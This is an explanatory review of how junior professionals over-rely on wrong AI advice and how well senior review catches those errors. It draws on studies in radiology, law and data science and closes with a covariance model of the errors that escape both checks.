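# Over-reliance on AI advice by junior professionals and its detection by expert review

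## The three-party workflow and the errors it is meant to stop

In hospitals, law firms and software companies, junior professionals now do part of their work with AI tools, and a more experienced colleague checks the result before it becomes final. When one person consults an AI tool and a second person checks the result, the process is called a three-party workflow, or human-human-AI workflow. It exists partly to train the less experienced person and partly to stop mistakes. Researchers have paid particular attention to over-reliance, which means accepting wrong AI advice. The second person is supposed to notice when the first has done this.

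### A missed fracture

Suppose a patient falls on an outstretched hand and has a wrist X-ray at an American teaching hospital. A first-year radiology resident, a qualified doctor in specialist training, reads the images with the help of a fracture-detection tool. The tool misses a thin crack in the wrist. The resident had paused over a faint line there, but such lines often aren't fractures and the tool didn't flag it, so the resident drafts a report describing the wrist as normal. The draft goes to the attending radiologist, the senior doctor who is responsible for the final reading. The attending reviews the images and the draft, and either spots the crack and corrects the report or signs it unchanged, in which case the patient goes home with an untreated fracture.

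Most of this story is ordinary. Fracture tools miss some fractures, though not many. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* (2026), a comparison on hip X-rays, the AI system missed 2 of 197 fractures outright and marked six more as doubtful, while radiologists missed 15 and marked 22 as doubtful. A resident who accepts such a tool's answer will usually be right, which makes its occasional errors harder to notice. The resident's use of AI is also common. *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?* (Garvey, 2025), an American Medical Association news article, describes AI tools as so widespread that the debate over whether residents should use them is effectively over.

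Accreditation rules and hospital policies set the attending's role. ACGME (2026), the body that accredits American residency programmes, requires direct supervision whenever a resident with less than a year of radiology rotations interprets a scan, meaning that the supervising physician is present or follows along in real time over a link. More senior residents have more independence. Under hospital policy at the University of Toledo (2023), residents go over films with an attending during the day, but at night and on weekends they often give a preliminary reading that an attending checks afterwards.

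### Roles, and four ways to take advice

The resident in this case is the *junior*, the less experienced professional who consults the AI tool and prepares the work. The attending is the *reviewer*, the more experienced professional who checks that work and can change or reject it. The labels describe positions in a sequence, not ranks, since a senior resident may review a first-year's reading and have an attending review their own. The junior need not be a trainee. In urgent care in Britain's National Health Service, a healthcare professional first interprets an X-ray, and a radiologist, radiographer or other trained reporter supplies the definitive report, according to *The technologies*, part of an assessment of AI fracture tools by NICE, which issues guidance to the service.

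The tool's advice is right or wrong, and the junior accepts it or rejects it, which gives four outcomes:

| | Junior accepts the advice | Junior rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The resident with the wrist X-ray is in the bottom left cell. *Under-reliance*, at the top right, is the opposite failure of rejecting correct AI advice, as when the tool marks a real crack and the resident dismisses it as a shadow. In the bottom right cell, the resident rejects wrong advice, which guarantees the right answer only when there are two options, such as fracture or no fracture. A resident choosing among a dozen diagnoses can reject the AI's wrong one and settle on a different wrong one.

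The table also leaves out what the junior would have answered alone, and researchers differ over whether that should count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the simple definitions above and ten used a stricter set, which also considers the person's answer before seeing the AI's. (Two used a third scheme, based on whether the technology's influence does good or harm.) Under the stricter definitions, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets them out, a person over-relies only if their first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and they switched. Keeping the right answer in that situation is called correct self-reliance, and the share of people who do so is called relative self-reliance. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, similarly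 say that a person over-relies when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively on their own.

If the resident would have called the faint line a fracture without the tool, all three definitions count the case as over-reliance. If the resident would have missed it anyway, the simple definition still counts it, the stricter set has no category for it, and the definition from Hunter and colleagues excludes it, because the tool did no worse than the resident would have done. The stricter definitions are better for working out how the AI affected the junior. The simple one is more practical for studying review, because a finished draft doesn't show what the junior first thought, and the fracture was missed in either case.

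Over-reliance is an event in a particular case. *Automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement, can cause it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) treats the two as nearly the same thing. But over-reliance can also occur without automation bias, when a junior weighs the advice with care but accepts it because they lack the knowledge to see what is wrong with it.

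*Anchoring* is being pulled towards an answer because one saw it first, whether it came from a person or a machine. The tool's blank result can anchor the resident, and the resident's "no fracture" can then anchor the attending. The obvious counter is an *independent judgement*, an answer formed before seeing the AI's or a colleague's. For the first reader, NICE's *Recommendations* on the same fracture tools suggest that the risk of over-reliance might fall if professionals interpret the X-ray before they look at the AI's result.

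### Counting what the reviewer does

The remaining terms describe the second half of the workflow. Say that a hundred draft reports reach the attending and ten of them are wrong. If the attending corrects seven, the *catch rate*, the share of errors in the submitted work that the reviewer corrects, is 70 per cent. The other three are *escaped errors*, which have passed both the junior and the reviewer. Reviewers can also do damage. If the attending deletes a real fracture from one of the ninety correct drafts, that is a *wrongful overturn*, a change that turns correct work into incorrect work, and the department now sends out four wrong reports. (The figures are invented; later sections take up the measured ones.)

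Counting the errors that escape review requires a source of truth independent of the reviewer, which hospitals often lack. Tippareddy, Ingole and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective Comparison of Fracture Detection Performance Before and After Implementation*, studied almost exactly the chain in the example at a Cleveland hospital that had installed an AI fracture tool. They had both a resident's and an attending's report for 1,516 patients. Residents detected 93.1 per cent of fractures after the tool was installed, up from 83.7 per cent before. The share of fracture-free cases they correctly cleared fell from 98.5 to 96.0 per cent, a drop just short of statistical significance. But the study treated the attending's final report as the truth, so a fracture that the tool, the resident and the attending all missed was recorded as no fracture. By this measure, every attending has a catch rate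 of 100 per cent and never overturns a correct reading. The design can show how a tool changes residents' agreement with attendings, but not whether the attendings are right.

*Disclosure* means telling the reviewer that the junior used AI, and for which part of the work. Writing "AI-assisted" at the foot of a report gives the attending very little information. A note that the tool found no fracture but that the resident wondered about a line near the joint would show the attending where to look.

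### Four versions of the review

Workflows with the same three parties differ a good deal in what the reviewer gets to see and when.

The simplest version of the workflow shows the reviewer the finished work but not the AI's output. In radiology, the reviewer also sees the original image. UTHealth Houston's *Teaching Physician Attestations*, a billing guide for doctors, says that when a resident prepares a reading, the attending must record that they personally looked at both the image and the resident's interpretation, and must either agree with the interpretation or edit it. Medicare, the American public insurer, does not pay for a countersignature alone. The attending in the example therefore has a fair chance of finding the crack, but cannot know that the resident's confidence came from a machine.

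In another version, the reviewer also sees the AI's part. Abdulnour and colleagues proposed a method of this kind for teaching hospitals, called DEFT-AI, which UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* describes as supervision of both the learner's thinking and the AI use. In Ochsner's summary for teaching physicians, *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, the supervisor asks for the learner's own reasoning and the prompts the learner typed, asks whether the learner read the sources the AI cited, and then asks where the learner's reasoning differed from the AI's and which was right. With the wrist X-ray, that conversation would probably bring up the faint line, but it would also show the attending the tool's wrong answer, and the attending could anchor on it too.

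A reviewer can also repeat the task, reading the X-ray before opening the resident's draft. This protects the reviewer's independent judgement but means doing the work twice. The definitive report in British urgent care comes close to this, since the radiologist or radiographer writes their own report instead of signing someone else's. Under NICE's guideline, the definitive report should be available before the patient is discharged, but clinical experts told NICE that it can be delayed by days to weeks, and by then staff have already used the first reading to decide whether to treat the patient.

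The version that takes the least reviewer time calls in the reviewer only when the first two parties disagree. Researchers use it to settle hard cases. Yogendra and colleagues (2024), in *Proceedings of ICIS SGCR-WIRES 2024*, had radiologists and residents in Singapore read 250 children's X-rays, some readers with AI and some without, and sent only the cases on which the groups differed to three specialist consultants. In daily work, the junior and the AI would be the two parties, and the rule would save a great deal of senior time. But it would not have helped the patient with the broken wrist, because the resident and the tool agreed and the X-ray would never have reached the attending. A junior who over-relies on the AI always agrees with it, so this workflow would miss every error of that kind.

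### One person and a machine

Most research on people working with AI lacks either a junior or a reviewer, depending on which role the human is taken to fill. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) reduces nearly all such arrangements to three. In the first, by far the most common, a person makes a judgement with AI assistance. In the second, a rule such as voting combines the person's answer with the machine's. In the third, the work is split, as in content moderation, where a model removes the obvious violations and passes the ambiguous posts to a human. The resident using the fracture tool is an example of the first. In a three-party workflow, the assisted judgement then goes to a reviewer who was not present when it was made.

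*From Review to Reuse* (2026) studied users who checked an AI agent's work themselves, some of whom could view a map of the steps the agent had taken. Those who cross-checked the map against the output judged the work correctly in 11 of 13 sessions. Those who looked at both but treated them as separate sources of information did so in 4 of 8. These numbers are small, but the users knew that the work was a machine's and could look into how the machine did it. An attending with a finished draft has neither advantage, because the draft reads as a colleague's opinion, which in a sense it is.

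### Why organisations expect it to work

Senior professionals checked the work of junior ones long before AI, so the three-party workflow asks for little that is new. *Human-in-the-loop*, by the London law firm Macfarlanes, likens AI to a junior team member whose drafts need checking, and calls human review "a natural extension of the traditional supervisory structures" of the profession. The structures, the people and often a professional duty to supervise are already in place. Supervision can also be finely matched to competence, as in ACGME's rules, which move residents from direct supervision towards feedback after the fact as they become more competent. An organisation that gives its juniors an AI tool can therefore believe that its senior review has not changed.

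Regulators rely on the same idea. NICE rated the clinical risk of AI fracture tools in urgent care as low, in part because the tools do not replace the definitive radiology review. In software, an engineer at Amazon followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and this was involved in one of several outages that the company reviewed in March 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that Amazon would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon denies introducing such a requirement and attributes the incident to a user error unrelated to AI.

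This workflow rests on the seldom-stated assumption that the reviewer makes different errors from the junior and the AI. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) sorts diagnostic cases into four groups: the physician and AI are both right, only the physician is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong, which it labels hard cases. An added reviewer can remove errors only in cases that the reviewer alone would get right. If the reviewer is also wrong, signing off makes another person responsible but leaves the error in place.

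There are decent reasons to expect the errors to differ. An attending has seen thousands more wrists than a first-year resident. Software, as NICE points out, does not get tired or distracted, so its mistakes should have different causes from those of a doctor at the end of a night shift. But some causes are shared. A crack may be so faint that all three miss it. In the hip study, radiologists paired with the AI had a sensitivity of 99.0 per cent, the same as the AI alone. With only two outright misses, that is thin evidence, though it is what one would see if the radiologists had overlooked the same fractures. Amazon's wiki is a clearer example, because a senior engineer who checked the tool's advice against the same outdated page would have found it confirmed. The workflow can also make errors coincide, since an attending who would have caught the crack without seeing an earlier reading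 may miss it after reading "no fracture".

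## How juniors come to accept wrong AI advice

How much wrong work reaches the attending depends on what the resident does when the tool is mistaken. Researchers usually study this by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. People seem to follow it for four reasons: they lack the knowledge to test it, they anchor on it, they search the material less after seeing it, or they take a polished answer for a correct one. Only the lack of knowledge is plainly a junior's problem, since the other three also occur in specialists with ten or twenty years of practice. Many of the experiments recruited such specialists, so it matters who took part in each.

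### Too little knowledge to test the answer

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a data-science problem from a real hiring test. The group was split equally among designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists. Working with a coding agent, an AI tool that writes and runs programs by itself, they had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data described how employees spent their working time but did not include who had left, as stated in the written brief.

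Without that record, someone has to invent a substitute, and the agent tended to make a mistake at this step. Suppose, for example, that it labels everyone who attends few meetings and sends few emails as "left". It then trains a model to predict that label from data that include the numbers of meetings and emails. The model relearns the agent's own rule, so its accuracy is 90 per cent or more, but that figure doesn't measure how well it predicts who actually leaves. Data scientists call this error label leakage.

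Fifteen participants got as far as training a model, and 11 of their notebooks, the documents that hold the code and results, contained the leak. None of those 11 people noticed. Only two participants in the study spotted the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists. To notice it, a person had to know how the agent had built the label or find 90 per cent accuracy suspicious, and novices have little idea what accuracy is believable. Some novices tried to check. One had several agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether its prototype met all the requirements, but both handed in complete notebooks that still contained the leak. A third kept reading after saying, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues".

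These novices were not all junior, because Ma and colleagues sorted people by their self-rated skill in data science. One novice was a software engineer with more than ten years in the role, and one expert was a junior data scientist. Of the people who trained a model, seven of nine novices and four of six experts missed the leak, which is hardly a difference with numbers this small. The experts could explain their work better afterwards, scoring 51 per cent on questions about it against the novices' 22 per cent, but three of the eight experts had left nearly everything to the agent and scored zero.

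Evidence from radiology separates the levels of training more clearly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Half of the estimates each group saw were deliberately wrong, differing from the correct version by at least 33 percentage points. Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

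Early-stage residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or routine screening, 77.3 per cent of the time with a correct AI estimate and 45.3 per cent of the time with a wrong one. Advanced residents' accuracy hardly changed, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. When the AI made a cancer look harmless, early-stage residents' accuracy fell from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent. They gave the wrong estimates a median confidence of 3 out of 5, while advanced residents gave them 1. Many early-stage residents seem to have doubted the wrong estimates without knowing what to use instead.

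The AI did not cause all of that drop. Nobody in the experiment worked without AI, so the figures compare good advice with bad advice, and a resident who would have got the case wrong alone counts as misled. This probably happened often, since even with a correct estimate the early-stage residents put only 44 per cent of the cancers in the right diagnostic category.

### Anchoring on the machine's answer

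Wrong AI advice may draw people away from a correct answer they could have reached alone. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) describes a study in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tried to measure this effect. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with AI, and then with AI plus heatmaps, which are coloured overlays marking the areas that influenced the AI's output. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one category on the standard scale for breast images, which made them wrong but still plausible.

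In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, and they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 per cent). In the other half, they decided first, and in 61 of 180 readings (33.9 per cent) they gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one. Pesapane and colleagues classify this second result as anchoring, which is confusing because these readers moved away from their initial answer. In its usual sense, the term better fits the readings in which the radiologists saw the recommendation first.

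The two rates are surprisingly close. If people favored an answer because it came first, radiologists who had already committed to a reading should have been much harder to sway. The AI-first rate may also overstate the effect of the advice, since it presumably includes radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category anyway, while the other rate counts only those who changed their minds. AI advice seems to influence people whether they see it before or after making their own judgment, which casts doubt on the common proposal that they should judge first.

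The least experienced pair of radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 41.7 per cent of AI-first readings and 38.3 per cent of AI-second readings, compared with 30.0 and 28.3 per cent for the most experienced pair. But there were only two radiologists at each level, and the AI-first gap is 25 readings against 18, so one unusually trusting reader could account for it. The AI was also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The researchers present the figures as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size in practice.

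### Looking less

When an AI tool finds nothing, readers also look at the image differently. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, whose median experience was 14 years, so they were not juniors. Each read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial tool that scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more. The researchers chose the set to include many of the tool's mistakes, among them 14 missed cancers and 14 false alarms.

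On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent when they read with it six weeks later. Their eyes also came to rest less often on these cases, at 0.44 fixations a second with AI against 0.47 without it. Taib and colleagues, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), take this as a sign of "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" where the AI had failed to mark the right area.

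Reduced search is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the readers' fixation rate fell by only about 6 per cent while their detection of these cancers nearly halved. Some readers probably looked straight at the cancer, were unsure, and dismissed it because it had no mark, as the resident did with the faint line on the wrist X-ray. The number of fixations per second does not show whether a reader never looked at a cancer or looked at it and dismissed it.

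The false alarms had the opposite effect. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that the readers correctly cleared, rose from 21 to 39 per cent when the tool wrongly marked something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers had wanted to follow up. The AI put three marks on it, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and with these in view only two readers still wanted to follow it up. The marks counted as errors, but a reader could easily take a score of 35 to mean that there was probably nothing there. If so, the readers were following the AI here too, and this time it happened to lead them to the right decision.

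Another explanation is that readers can examine a mark and reject it, but have nothing to examine when the tool shows no marks. The median reading time fits this explanation, at 25 seconds when the tool showed no marks and 34 seconds when it showed four or more, though extra marks would take extra time in any case. Hall also notes that the readers had years of experience with mammograms but little with AI, and they might have learned with practice to distrust the absence of marks.

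A narrower search can be more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), a Dutch eye-tracking experiment, radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. According to Technology Networks' *AI support improves accuracy in breast cancer screening*, the experiment involved 12 radiologists and 150 cases, half of them with cancer. Letting the tool direct one's eyes helps when it points to the right place, but makes lesions it leaves unmarked easier to miss. It is unknown how much a resident's search would narrow. In one of the editorials published with the British experiment, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna asks for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists.

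### Fluency, sources and explanations

Unlike a fracture tool, which returns only a mark or a blank, a language model answers in polished, confident paragraphs. There is limited evidence for the popular worry that juniors take this polish as a sign of sound thinking. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the effect plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Another review, *Large language models in emergency medicine education* (2026), traces the warning that fluent output misleads inexperienced learners to opinion pieces and surveys. Researchers have, however, tested related features, such as citations and written reasons.

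In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. Only three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. They answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

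The gap is large, but the convincing citations were not assigned at random. Physicians who were already wavering may have judged the source more favorably and used it to justify changing their minds. Still, a junior who checks that a source exists and appears to support the AI's advice has done what most guidance on using AI recommends, and in these cases that was not enough to catch the error.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, for instance whether it credited the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". In most rounds they saw a verdict from GPT-4, a language model, sometimes with a written reason, highlighted words or both. The researchers arranged for the verdict to be right 80 per cent of the time. Written reasons made people more likely to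 accept the verdict, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When it was wrong, tutors misjudged 66.0 per cent of items if they saw only the verdict and 75.0 per cent if they also saw a reason. For the online participants, the figures were 75.5 and 79.7 per cent. Highlighting had no significant effect on acceptance of either right or wrong verdicts.

Findings on visual explanations conflict. In Milan, heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong advice, to 17.8 per cent when the AI came first and 17.2 per cent when it came second. The least experienced readers improved most, from 41.7 to 20.0 per cent in the AI-first cases. But the heatmap round came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic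 accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. That study deserves more weight because it was far larger.

A polished appearance can mislead just as a good argument can. After the main task, Ma and colleagues had their participants review a flawed analysis without AI. More than half of them caught most of the errors that the text stated openly. None caught the error in a passage that explained what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlation was −0.005, which is practically zero. To find that error, they had to compare the sentence with the number. Participants who started with more trust in AI were more confident in their output at the end of the main task, but graders rated their notebooks no higher.

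People who have been taught how language models fail can still accept wrong advice from them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Because the other three recommendations were sound, each wrong one probably lowered the score for its case by more than 14 points. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial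 in which researchers planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations to 72 AI-trained physicians. Warning cues about the accuracy of the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

### Do novices rely more than experts?

The best-known evidence that juniors accept wrong AI advice comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. In *AI bias may impair accuracy*, a report by the Radiological Society of North America, the researchers said they wanted to use eye-tracking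 next, a method that Taib and colleagues later used.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a sharper contrast in a smaller experiment, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI reported an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers judged the scan clear in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers judged it clear in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

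The table sets these results beside the other experiments that compared levels of experience.

| Experiment | What it measured | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings, with right advice and then wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* | Scans called clear, without AI and then with a false AI finding | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
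| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct next step, with right advice and then wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Pesapane and colleagues | Wrong advice followed, AI seen first | 41.7% | 30.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Wrong answers on items the AI gets wrong, without AI and then with it | 53.6% → 79.6% | 51.6% → 69.6% |

All five point the same way, so novices probably do rely more on AI advice. The evidence that experts can be trusted to resist wrong advice is weaker. The very experienced readers in the 2023 experiment still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong, and the screening readers in Taib's experiment had been reading mammograms for 14 years. The two experiments in which experienced people resisted wrong advice were both small, and in one of them the more resistant group consisted of senior residents reading text descriptions.

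The tutoring result is the main evidence for the claim that experts also reject good advice. The last row of the table averages the four rounds in which people had the AI's help. (The study's own overall figures, 74 and 66 per cent, include the round without it.) On items where the AI was wrong, more than half of the answers were wrong even when nobody had seen its verdict, so most of what the study counts as over-reliance would have happened anyway. Seeing the verdict raised the error rate on these items by about 26 percentage points among the online participants and 18 among the tutors. On items where the AI was right, the tutors answered wrongly 18 per cent of the time and the online participants 11 per cent. Since the AI was usually right, the tutors' scepticism caused more errors than it prevented, and their overall accuracy was lower than the online participants'.

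But these experts had a mean age of 22, and without AI they judged the praise no better than the online participants did (69.6 per cent correct against 71.4). Their professional training may have given them confidence without greater skill at this task. Among the radiology residents, whose training did bring skill, the advanced group trusted correct estimates more than the early-stage group did (median confidence of 5 against 4). Rejecting good advice may therefore have less to do with expertise than with confidence that exceeds skill, though one experiment with young tutors cannot settle this.

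Experienced people can also use bad advice as a starting point and improve on it, which novices mostly cannot do. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians, most of them highly experienced, a set of difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case the physician chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and a panel of five specialists had rated every possible combination in advance. One group saw a single treatment recommended by an AI system that was often wrong on such cases. In that group, 56.3 per cent of decisions were optimal, compared with the 31.8 per cent that would have been optimal if the physicians had always followed the AI.

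The AI's advice did influence the physicians. They picked the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.0 per cent for physicians who had not seen the advice, and they were drawn to it about as strongly when it was poor. But when it was poor they also tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, with slightly more fluid or slightly less of the drug, and those choices were far more often optimal than choices further away. Some wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time with the AI and 47.1 per cent without it. This difference was not statistically significant, so the advice may not have helped them, but they still did better than the AI. The experiment had no junior group, so it does not show whether residents could have done the same.

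### What juniors gain

Novices who readily follow AI advice are harmed when it is wrong, but they also benefit when it is right, which is most of the time outside experiments. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes a German study in which internal medicine and emergency doctors read chest X-rays significantly better with AI annotations, while radiologists, who had less to gain, improved only slightly.

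The most encouraging result for juniors comes from law. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a court rules for a debt collector because the person sued never responds. Court staff in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case to check that the collector's papers meet more than a dozen legal requirements. The researchers reviewed 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented it altogether. They built an assistant that recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each requirement and quotes the passage in the case file that it relies on.

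Researchers tested the AI assistant on 66 law students who had never done this work. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. The researchers randomly chose which students got the assistant. Those who had it were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. On one requirement, whether the evidence supported the balance at which the original lender had written off the debt, accuracy rose from 86 to 95 per cent. The students over-relied on some wrong recommendations, but only in a few cases per requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and their gains from its correct advice outweighed the losses from over-reliance.

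These novices did much better than the early-stage residents partly because they got better advice. The assistant was right on 87 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the requirement, whereas half of the estimates shown to the residents were wrong. The novices' advice was also easy to check. A student who doubted a payment date could open the quoted page and read it, which takes no legal experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to check. The leak in the data-science notebooks was very hard to spot because no single line was wrong, and a person had to understand the whole construction to see it.

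Laboratory experiments include so many planted errors that they exaggerate how often juniors will meet wrong advice, but they may not exaggerate how often juniors accept it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an evaluation of a language model in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, or 7.8 per cent. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final record, though clinicians might have written some of them without the model's help. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure rates and no serious harm that its investigators attributed to the tool.

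AI advice also changes which errors are left for a reviewer to find. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave 215 wrong answers out of 736 before they saw the model's advice and 128 afterwards. That is a large improvement, but in 23 of those 128 cases, nearly a fifth, the physician had been right before consulting the model.

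## How many errors a second check removes

An AI mistake becomes an escaped error only if the junior accepts it and the reviewer then misses it, so the expected number of escaped errors is a product:

escaped errors = cases × AI error rate × junior's acceptance rate for wrong advice × reviewer's miss rate for accepted errors

The miss rate is 100 per cent minus the catch rate.

### A department with 1,000 cases

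Suppose a department handles 1,000 cases with an AI tool that is wrong in 100 of them. The junior accepts 60 per cent of the wrong advice, so 60 errors reach the reviewer. When the department tested the reviewer on a random sample of the AI's mistakes, the reviewer missed half. Multiplying these figures suggests that 30 of the 100 errors escape, which looks like a respectable result.

That figure is probably too low, because mistakes differ in how hard they are to see. Say that 50 of the AI's errors are subtle and 50 are obvious, and that both people do much worse on the subtle ones:

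| | AI errors | Junior accepts | Errors reaching reviewer | Reviewer misses | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 50 | 90% | 45 | 80% | 36 |
| Obvious | 50 | 30% | 15 | 20% | 3 |
| All | 100 | 60% | 60 | 65% | 39 |

The junior still accepts 60 per cent of wrong advice on average, and the reviewer would still miss half of a random sample of the AI's mistakes. However, 39 of every 100 AI mistakes get past both of them, rather than 30, because the junior has already rejected most of the obvious errors, which the reviewer is good at catching. Subtle errors make up half of the AI's mistakes but three quarters of those in the submitted work. The reviewer catches 35 per cent of this harder mixture, compared with the 50 per cent the test suggested.

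The formula is correct, and gives 39 with a miss rate of 65 per cent. The result is wrong when someone uses a miss rate measured elsewhere, such as in a test whose planted errors no junior has filtered.

### The covariance

The nine extra errors come from the covariance of the two failure rates, which measures how far they rise and fall together. On subtle errors, the junior's acceptance rate and the reviewer's miss rate are both 30 percentage points above their averages. On obvious errors, both are 30 points below. The product of the two deviations is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 in either case, so the covariance is 0.09, and

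average of (acceptance × miss) = average acceptance × average miss + covariance

0.39 = 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.09

Out of 100 AI errors, 39 escape both checks. Multiplying the two people's miss rates gives only 30. The other nine escape because both people fail on the same hard cases, so the second check is weakest where the first has already failed.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses the same equation for software that one party writes and another verifies. Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the verifier's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A result of 1 means that the builder and verifier fail independently. In the invented department, the ratio is 65 to 50, or 1.3.

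A reviewer can miss the same errors as the junior even without being influenced by them. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) modelled two checks on one computer program. They assumed that, for any particular fault, whether one check finds it doesn't affect whether the other does. Even so, a fault that the first check misses is more likely to be a hard one, so the second check is more likely to miss it too. They proved that two checks let through more faults than multiplying their miss rates predicts exactly when the covariance between their chances of missing each fault is positive. For two checks of the same kind, the covariance is positive unless every fault is equally hard to find. An attending who anchors on the resident's "no fracture" becomes more likely to miss the fracture, which adds to the overlap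 that already existed.

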